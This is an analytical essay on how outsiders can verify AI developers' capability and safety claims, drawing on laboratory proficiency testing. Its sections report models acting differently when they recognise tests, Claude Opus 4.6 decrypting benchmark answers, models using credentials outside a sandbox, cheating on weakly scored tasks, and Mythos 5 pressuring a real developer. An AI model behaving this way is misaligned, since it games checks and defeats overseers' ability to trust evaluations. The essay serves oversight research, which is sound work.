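In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second one, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, took this to mean that the model had gained new abilities since its launch a month before. But Epoch attributes the Cooling Tower result to the version that Glasswing's participants had received on 7 April. AISI's first figures therefore seem to describe an earlier, weaker version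 than the one Anthropic's partners were already using. The o3 comparison also involved different versions of a model, but in that case the developer had tested a stronger version than the public got.

The rise from three successes to six is also weak evidence by itself. Given nine successes in twenty attempts between them, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more persuasive because no other model had completed that simulation.

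Epoch's June review of the public evidence combined benchmark scores into a single index. On that index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The early version of Mythos Preview scored close to GPT-5.5, which explains why some commentators had seen little difference between the two models. Several benchmarks were also so nearly solved that they could no longer distinguish between strong models.

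Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting known flaws. That is probably right, but the evidence is not entirely independent, because much of the jump came from four sets of tests, including Anthropic's own SCONE-Bench.

Epoch could not confirm that the model was equally far ahead at finding flaws. No public benchmark for this was still hard enough to be useful, so Epoch counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations had recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Other partners were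 more enthusiastic, and Mozilla judged the model as good as an elite security researcher.

An outsider could settle much of this by having an older model search the same software on the same budget as Mythos Preview, then counting the real flaws each model found. The test would need access to Mythos Preview, but not to its internals.

### Confirming that a model cannot do something

Another team can check a reported score by repeating the procedure that produced it. This is much less useful for checking a claim that a model lacks an ability. If the developer's prompts were poor, an outsider who repeats them will get the same low score and may wrongly take it as confirmation. In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower simulation, but AISI warned that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck on ordinary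 computing sections. The newer version then completed the simulation. AISI also found that performance was still rising at the largest computing budget it used, so any failure in these tests might only mean that the budget ran out.

The stakes are highest for biological weapons. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined the tests that eight developers had published by June 2025. Benchmarks with fixed answers made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had scored almost perfectly on most of the public benchmarks. One exception was a test of practical virology, on which OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. o3's score is too high to be reassuring, but it does not prove that the model is dangerous.

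Other tests might be more informative, but the developers published too little about them. Anthropic ran a trial to measure how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a bioweapon, compared with using the internet alone. The internet-only score was 25%, and one of Anthropic's thresholds for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement, which would apparently require a score of 125%. Ho and Berg could not tell whether the scale went that high. If it stopped at 100%, no model could have crossed the threshold. They accepted that disclosing some details might help an attacker, but doubted that disclosing the scale's range would.

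A company gains by overstating its model's skill at mathematics, but a finding of dangerous biological skill can bring extra safeguards, costs and delay. The worry with tests for dangerous biological skill is therefore that the reported score is too low. Ho and Berg found no statement from four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) about whether they had run such tests. Developers also rarely ran each other's private tests, so a model might look safer than a rival only because its developer had tested it less thoroughly.

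Sceptics about the risk point out that making a weapon takes manual skill and a well-equipped laboratory, which these written tests don't measure. Trials in a real laboratory would be better evidence, but they could exaggerate a model's help if the task was too simple or the organisers supplied equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. They could also understate it if the trial was short and the volunteers were less determined than a real attacker.

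Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but also no good basis for ruling it out. Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly exclude the risk, and they thought this was largely justified. When the evidence can't settle whether a model has an ability, the decision depends on where the burden of proof lies, and Anthropic required evidence that the model was safe.

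### Why outside measurement is getting harder

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is how long skilled people take. METR's original plot showed this horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the plot with tasks that would take people far longer and with more open-ended ones.

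When horizons double that quickly, evaluators run out of hard tasks. Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that even an updated set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that separates the leading models and noted that one or two extra successes would noticeably raise a model's result.

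Longer tasks take more work to prepare because people must do them first. Timing three people on each of 100 tasks that take 20 hours would require 6,000 hours of skilled work, or about three years of full-time work for one person. If the original trend held, the best models would handle tasks twice as long four months later.

The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's trend is more reliable than its figure for any one model.

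Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Even the trend therefore needs careful reading, because going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

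Work that depends on judgement is even harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Another team could repeat this exercise and reach a different score simply because its members had a different idea of a good evaluation. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

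Developers sometimes report worse results than outside estimates suggest. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared companies' internal results with METR-style horizons estimated from other benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because they compare an extrapolation with results on work that each company selected and judged in its own way. But gaps this large suggest that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day's work in any office job.

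For some claims, outsiders have no test to rerun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and the relevant evidence was mostly in confidential records. Anthropic let METR see these records but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Researchers at both organisations were still very unsure how to interpret the evidence they had seen.

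## How can a test be passed when the claim is false?

An accurate, repeatable score can still support a false claim. This happens when whoever takes the test already knows the answers, takes more care than in ordinary work, or publishes only the best of several results. It also happens when the test material differs from the material encountered in actual use. Reruns like Epoch's catch few of these problems.

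### Knowing the answers

A laboratory that is unsure about a proficiency sample can send it to another laboratory and report the result as its own. Its score then reflects the other laboratory's skill. Section 493.801 of the CLIA regulations bans this practice, known as referral. According to FindLaw's *Condition*, the laboratory must keep its proficiency records for at least two years, including the signed statement that staff treated the samples like patients' specimens.

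Enforcement can depend on such paperwork. In 1999 CMS accused one laboratory of sending samples to another or working on them with it. The accused laboratory replied that the agency had misunderstood how it dated its worksheets, according to a decision from HHS, the agency's parent department.

Laboratories sometimes refer proficiency samples to another laboratory by accident. A laboratory may send every HIV-positive specimen elsewhere for confirmation, and a technician who treats a proficiency sample like a patient's will send it too. In 2012 Ohio State University's medical centre reported that it had inadvertently referred samples, and CMS moved to revoke its certificate and stop its Medicare payments, according to The Dark Report (2012). Such a severe penalty for a self-reported mistake gives other laboratories a reason not to report theirs.

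CMS later softened its approach. According to CAP Today, a referral would count as improper but not intentional if it exactly followed the laboratory's written procedures for patients and was not a repeat offence within two inspection cycles. A laboratory that sent out only one of two HIV-positive samples could still lose its certificate, presumably because this looks like checking a doubtful answer. G2 Intelligence reports that for repeat offenders and laboratories that report another's results as their own, CMS proposed revoking the certificate and banning the owner and operator, each for at least a year, with a possible fine.

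An AI model can learn a benchmark's answers from its training text or find them during the test. BrowseComp measures how well a model tracks down obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that benchmark answers leak onto public pages through academic papers, blog posts and discussions on the software site GitHub. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. An answer that a model gets this way is correct but isn't evidence of its ability to search, and only someone who reads the logs can tell how the model got it.

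A model that would get 70% on fresh questions scores 73% if it has memorised a tenth of the test, so even a little leakage matters. Developers can search their training data for the questions, but a simple text search misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders rarely have the data. Benchmark authors often add a canary string, a unique code that helps developers filter the test files out of training data. A model that can recite the code has probably seen a file containing it, but anyone who copies a question into a blog post may omit the code.

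Outsiders can also write new questions of equal difficulty and see whether the score drops. To have an 80% chance of detecting that three-point gap, they would need about 3,500 questions in each set, which is more than Humanity's Last Exam contains.

The usual remedy is a secret test set. Keeping one is expensive because somebody has to write new questions as old ones leak, and secrecy stops outsiders from finding mistakes in the answer key. The set also becomes less secret with use, since evaluators normally reach a closed model through its developer's servers and so give the developer the questions.

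*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes. Developers who run their own models for the site can collect every prompt those models receive. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Familiarity with the kind of question was enough to raise the score, without a leaked answer key. A contract can forbid a developer from keeping an evaluator's questions, but the evaluator has few ways to check compliance.

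### Taking special care

Finding out whether laboratories handle proficiency samples with unusual care requires sending them the same material both openly and disguised as patient specimens. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001) did this with up to 42 certified laboratories in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*. Each sample had a known lead level, and a result was acceptable if it fell within 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10% of the target, whichever was greater. When the laboratories knew they were handling test samples, 4.5% of their results were unacceptable, compared with 17.7% when the samples arrived as routine patient specimens.

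The researchers concluded that about 60% of laboratories made special efforts on open samples, but that most of the differences were clinically insignificant and unlikely to affect a laboratory's overall standing. This conclusion understates the problem at some laboratories. In the study's first phase, seven of 22 laboratories passed the open test but scored below the 80% pass mark on disguised samples, and two of the seven had gross discrepancies. If every laboratory had the average error rate and errors were independent, about 2% would fail an open five-sample round and 22% would fail a disguised one.

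Blind testing is hard to organise because it needs an invented patient, a plausible order and a sample that passes through ordinary handling without attracting attention. For *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988) sent open and disguised samples to 50 commercial laboratories. The laboratories appeared to miss more drugs in the disguised samples, but the researchers had serious difficulty running the blind tests and comparing the two sets of results.

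Blind testing can work as a routine, though. In *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe how the Houston Forensic Science Center mixes invented cases into its real work in fields from toxicology to firearms. Staff first had to study how each section received its evidence so that the fakes would be convincing. This lets the centre test its whole quality system, but because it makes and submits the samples itself, the programme is blind but not independent. Parsons and colleagues suggested that even occasional blind samples might deter laboratories from giving test samples special treatment.

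AI models increasingly recognise tests. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. By June 2026, Anthropic was describing evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized", meaning that it does not always appear in the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

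Anthropic had an investigator review transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2's behavioural tests using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and had a judge model score each one. In 43% of transcripts, the evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company published little or nothing on how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This matters because awareness does not undermine a test if the model would have done the same thing anyway.

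Its absence makes good results hard to read. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, covers tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5. Suppose that a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share r of them. Its rate of bad behaviour when it suspects nothing is then

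true rate = measured rate ÷ (1 − r).

A measured rate of 3.1% would mean 6.2% in real use if r were 50%, and 31% if r were 90%. For recognition to explain the whole fall from 39%, Mythos 5.2 would have had to recognise about 92% of the scenarios and behave perfectly in them, even if Mythos 5 had recognised none. That is a lot to assume, so better training probably accounts for part of the improvement. The 43% figure comes from a different set of tests, so it cannot be used to work out how much.

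*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that is closer to the blood-lead design. Models received a task with an obvious chance to cheat, with and without an opening line that called it a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Who took the test | What counted as a failure | Told it was a test | Not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified laboratories | Unacceptable blood-lead result | 4.5% | 17.7% |
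| Claude Fable 5.1 | Run with a shortcut | 53% | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Run with a shortcut | 7% | 34% |

The author calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and reports one task, chosen because an earlier experiment suggested it would be revealing. The added line may also have worked as a hint to behave well, whether or not the model had guessed that it was in a test. The 34% may be too low, since the model could have recognised some of the unlabelled runs as tests. Evaluators cannot be sure that a model failed to recognise a disguised test, whereas a laboratory technician has no reason to suspect a well-disguised sample.

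Experts can therefore disagree about why a model behaved as it did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but differed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Realistic tests can also affect outsiders. During AISI's test, Mythos 5 pressured a real software developer who had no part in it. Evaluators can prevent this by sealing the test off from the outside world, but a sealed environment is easier to recognise.

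### Publishing only the best result

A developer can accurately report one score and still mislead by leaving out the others. Suppose it tests ten equally good variants of a model on a benchmark with a standard error of 2.5 points, about the size of Epoch's. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores will be, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the variants' true score, an overstatement of almost 4 points.

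| Equally good variants tested | Average overstatement by the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.4 points |
| 3 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 3.8 points |
| 27 | 5.0 points |

Epoch's comparison would have missed an overstatement of four points more often than not. Laboratories can also overstate a test's accuracy when they validate it. If a laboratory tries ten cut-off values on a single group of patients and publishes the most accurate one, the test will probably be less accurate on the next group. Theranos went further and deleted unfavorable data points.

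On Chatbot Arena, a user sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests.

Singh and colleagues analysed two million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that the Arena let a few companies test several private variants at once and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Google had ten between January and March, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

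To measure the advantage, the researchers entered one model twice without telling the Arena that the two entries were identical. The entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The gap is within the margin of error of about 20 points either way, so luck alone could put one entry above four models that outranked the other. Two different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Developers have good reasons to compare variants before a release, and part of this second gap may reflect a real difference in quality, so the higher score is overstated only to the extent that it reflects luck.

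The total effect is less certain. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its rivals. The experiment with identical entries is the most convincing evidence because it does not depend on simulation or guesses about anyone's motives.

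Another, simpler problem with Llama 4 was that Meta advertised an Arena score for one version of Llama 4 Maverick and released a different version for download. The advertised version was experimental and tuned for conversation, and users could not get the model that voters had judged. Singh and colleagues point out that nothing guaranteed that the model on the leaderboard matched the publicly available one. The released Maverick's GPQA score did hold up when Epoch reran the test, so a sound result on one benchmark is little evidence of how a developer obtained its score on another.

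Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. In the example above, choosing the best of three would still add about two points, so the limit would help much less than full publication. Developers could remove most of the bias by testing the chosen variant again on new questions and reporting only the second score, since luck in the first round does not carry over. Reusing the original questions would work less well, because the variant may have won because it happens to suit them.

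Registering tests in advance would deal with omitted results more generally. Medical researchers already register clinical trials before they start, so others can notice when a result is never published. An AI developer could record the model version, the benchmark and the number of attempts before each run it might publish. This would add paperwork and could reveal unreleased models to competitors, though a registry could keep entries sealed until release. It would not stop a developer from practising in private and registering only the variant that did well. An outside body can count the runs if it holds the questions, but nobody outside the company can count them on a public benchmark.

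### Samples unlike real work

Proficiency samples have to survive shipping and stay stable until many laboratories have tested them, and manufacturers often process them in ways that change how they behave. For example, WSLH Proficiency Testing explains that most blood-count proficiency samples give correct values only when the instrument runs in quality-control mode. One laboratory attached its own barcode to a sample, so the instrument analyzed it as a patient's blood and the laboratory failed part of the test. Laboratory scientists call a material commutable if it behaves like real specimens across different test methods. If the material is not commutable, a good laboratory can fail the test, and a laboratory whose method gives wrong results only on real blood can pass it.

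Test samples may also be too easy. *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing* (Reilly, 1999) compared how 188 laboratories identified fungi in New York's open programme with how 88 of them identified the same species in specimens from patients. Error rates were similar for *Candida albicans*, a common yeast, but significantly higher in patients' specimens for several other species. One likely reason is that the open programme used ideal examples grown in the best conditions. The blood-lead study used the same material in both settings, so it isolated the effect of special care. Reilly's study cannot separate that effect from the effect of easier samples, but patients face the combined gap in accuracy.

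Using patient specimens avoids the problem. For tests outside mandatory proficiency testing, laboratories must verify accuracy at least twice a year, and CMS suggests splitting a patient's specimen with another laboratory that offers the same test. This is cheap and realistic, but the correct result is unknown. If the two laboratories disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong, and if both have the same fault, they will agree on a wrong result.

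AI benchmarks also tend to be tidy, with clear instructions, a self-contained task and an answer key. Work by peralice suggests that this can hide a lot about how models behave on ordinary tasks. On a benchmark of tasks built to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, and Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often. But Fable 5.2 also exploited the scoring system of an ordinary programming task that happened to be weakly scored. The author tentatively suggests that the two models exploit weak scoring about equally often. A company that chose Fable 5.2 for its honesty on the artificial tasks might therefore see a much smaller drop in cheating than it expected in its own work.

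Evaluators can reduce the mismatch by drawing tasks from real use, and developers can keep monitoring a model after release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes an appendix on how the company uses automated tools to monitor internal use of its models. Monitoring real use also helps with evaluation awareness, because real tasks give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. But a person or another AI model must read people's private work, usually without an answer key, and any harm may have happened before the reviewer finds it.

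Rare faults are also easy to miss. If reviewers check n randomly chosen uses and find no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. A review of 3,000 conversations that finds no violations is therefore compatible with one violation in every 1,000, or 1,000 a day for a model that handles a million conversations daily. The estimate assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they see. Outsiders cannot repeat the review unless the developer shares the records.

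## How much access does an outside evaluator need, and how much is given?

Outside evaluators depend on the developer for the model, the documents that explain it and the time to test it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these as three separate kinds of access, since a developer may provide much of one and little of another. A shortage of one limits the value of the others. For example, an evaluator who gets a thousand pages of documents and three days to use them will leave most of them unread.

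There are three levels of access to the model itself. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the responses. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and some ability to change the model through fine-tuning, which is extra training on the evaluator's own examples. White-box access is full access to the model, including its activations, which are the numbers its network computes as it runs.

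### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine the three kinds of access into levels called AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Prompts and answers, the model's written reasoning, a version that doesn't refuse, control over the safety filters | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' verdicts on each request | Adds full use of the model's internals and of the filters |
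| Information | Topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Adds deployment settings and a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full test reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

The most useful item at AL1 is a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. With this version and the filters off, an evaluator is much less likely to mistake a refusal for a lack of ability, a problem that makes a low hacking score for Claude Fable 5.2 hard to interpret. But the evaluator can still try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and so may miss a skill that appears only with an unusual prompt. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved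 unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

At AL2, evaluators can fine-tune the model, which makes the result depend less on clever prompts. If a small amount of extra training brings out a skill, the model probably had most of it already. The result may overstate the danger from ordinary users, who often cannot fine-tune the model, so evaluators should treat it as an upper limit. Fine-tuning also does little to show whether a model behaves well only because it recognises the test.

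At AL3 an evaluator can search the activations for signs of such recognition, and alter them to see whether the behaviour changes. On open models, whose internals anyone can download, white-box methods have exposed harmful behaviour that prompting missed. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted these methods on a closed model. Even with AL3 access, a written test about pathogens may be a poor guide to what a novice could do in a real laboratory, and the developer may change the model between the test and the release.

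The levels are useful shorthand but not yet a common standard. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts them for a task force at RUSI, a British defence think tank, but places the model's raw written reasoning at AL2. *Frontier AI Auditing* also counts it as grey-box. A developer that reports "AL1 access" could therefore mean access with or without that reasoning, so a plain list of what the evaluator received would be more informative.

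The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim. Black-box access is enough to confirm most claims that a model can do something, if the evaluator can match the developer's setup. To confirm that a model cannot do something, an evaluator needs the version that doesn't refuse requests, preferably the ability to fine-tune it, and plenty of time. To check a safeguard, an evaluator must attack it both with and without knowledge of how it works, since a real attacker may or may not have that knowledge. Access to the model's internals matters most for checking the claim that its good behavior doesn't depend on detecting a test.

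### What a clean run of tests rules out

If a dangerous behaviour never appears in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. The same limit applies to a review of real conversations. If the true rate is p, the chance of never seeing the behaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

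Fifty trials without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so the evaluator would need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim.

Time and query limits therefore matter a great deal for agents, whose tasks can run for hours. If each trial takes two hours and the evaluator can run ten at once on the developer's servers, a week of running day and night allows 840 trials, enough to rule out rates above 0.36%. Twenty working days, or four calendar weeks, allow 3,360 trials and lower that bound to just under 0.1%. If the evaluator loses three days of a one-week window getting the software to work, only 480 trials remain and the bound rises to 0.6%.

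Losing three days is quite plausible. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists obstacles evaluators face, including "crushingly low rate limits" and faults that appear only after hours of running. Without telling the evaluator, developers sometimes update a model during the evaluation or substitute a weaker version when their servers are busy. If that happens halfway through 3,000 clean trials, the evaluator has 1,500 trials on each of two models and can rule out only rates above 0.2% for either.

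Access to a model's word probabilities can greatly reduce the testing an evaluator needs to do in simple cases. If a model gives a particular dangerous one-word answer once in 2,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 6,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read the 0.05% from one query. This is harder with an agent, which may reach the same harmful result through many different sequences of actions.

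Even so, three thousand clean runs of an office task are weak evidence of how the model would behave with access to a power station or when an attacker chooses the prompt.

### What evaluators get in practice

At the turn of 2026, most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as any member of the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* surveyed the field and found that a few got earlier or deeper access, which was usually black-box, often lasted only days, and rarely exceeded a few weeks. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and Britain's AISI had at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That is well short of the 20 working days in AL1, the lowest of the three levels, which is also the period deemed adequate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice.

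Evaluators were given even less information about the models. They rarely if ever saw training data or even basic documents about how the developer had trained the model. In one case, OpenAI told METR that its findings did not contradict the company's own results. Such a comparison could alert an evaluator to a mistake, but the evaluator has to trust the company's report of it. Companies also often declined to promise that they would keep the evaluators' questions out of their training data.

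METR has had some of the deepest access, mostly at Anthropic. METR (2025) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, that is, of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR was checking an argument rather than a score, so it needed to see the evidence behind it. According to the full review (METR, 2025), Anthropic provided an unredacted copy of the report, a draft critique by one of its own teams, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees.

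Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6. It answered more than two dozen questions, and METR (2026) used four criteria to judge the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Such a review takes little effort and makes a redacted document more credible, because readers learn whether an independent reviewer thought the omissions were reasonable. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR (2026) reviewed the new version too.

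Access widened in 2026. In a pilot covering February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Evaluators who test only released models would miss any risks from stronger models that companies use only internally.

The terms still vary a lot, even between the same two organisations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, done for METR, as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting "employee-like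 access" to the company. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

For its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR also read a private version of the company's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The lightweight review covered a different section of the risk report, so comparing the two does not show how much the extra access changed METR's view. An outsider with only the public model probably could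 not have reached the November conclusion.

Anthropic is also bringing in the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators are to observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and releases them, and speak directly to employees. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

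OpenAI and Anthropic tried a different arrangement in 2025, assessing the safety of each other's models. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts the exchange among that year's promising developments. A rival has expertise and computing power that a nonprofit can seldom match, but it is also the evaluator from which a developer most wants to hide its methods, which limits how deep such an exchange can go. Each company also has a commercial interest in its findings and may be tempted to go easy on a partner that will evaluate it in return.

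Governments can keep secrets, and some developers have given government evaluators more access than ordinary users get. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several versions of their safety filters, along with design details, known weaknesses and the scores that the filters gave to individual requests. This information let the testers target their attacks much more precisely than an ordinary user could, and they found problems that the developers fixed before release. AISI's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview also relied on access that the public did not have. The American centre relies on voluntary agreements, and in 2025 the government refocused it on national security, including the risks of foreign AI systems.

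### The case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that black-box tests of deception are losing value because models increasingly recognise them. It cites an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on o3. When the researchers deleted passages of o3's reasoning in which it considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

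The experiment is strong evidence that o3's suspicion of being tested made it behave better, because the researchers changed only that suspicion and observed the result. But they had to edit the model's written reasoning, which requires more than black-box access and much less than full access to its internals. The result therefore supports a more modest request for access than the one in the article's title.

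The argument for giving evaluators access to activations is that a model can suspect it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. Anthropic searched Claude Mythos Preview's activations with probes, small detectors trained to recognise a particular pattern. The model mentioned that it might be in a test 0.8% of the time, while this search found unspoken signs of that suspicion 6.5% of the time. But probes can give false positives. If only the 0.8% were real and the probe wrongly flagged 5.7% of the remaining cases, it would also report about 6.5%. An outside evaluator with access to the activations could measure the probe's error rate on cases with known answers, rather than having to trust the developer's figure.

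Apollo Research makes three requests:

- Evaluators should get, at minimum, the model's raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and activations.
- A developer that can suppress a model's awareness of being tested should let outsiders use the same control. Anthropic did this internally with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased.
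- Outsiders should have the same kinds of access that the developer used for its own evaluations, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

The last of these, which Apollo calls access parity, is the easiest to defend, because the developer has already built the tools and decided that it needed them to reach its own conclusions. Access parity would not help with a developer that never looks inside its models, and on its own it could even give that developer a reason not to look. The fixed minimum in the first request closes this gap. Apollo Research evaluates models for the leading developers, so it has a professional interest in deeper access, but that does not weaken the o3 experiment.

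### What developers stand to lose

The most serious worry is theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. But Meta had let those researchers download the model, and evaluators can study weights without taking a copy away.

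Trade secrets can leak through much shallower access. Hurel and colleagues cite researchers who extracted part of a commercial model through its public interface. They also cite OpenAI's allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used mass queries to copy the abilities of OpenAI's models. Limiting evaluators to black-box access therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Documents can also reveal secrets, and an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

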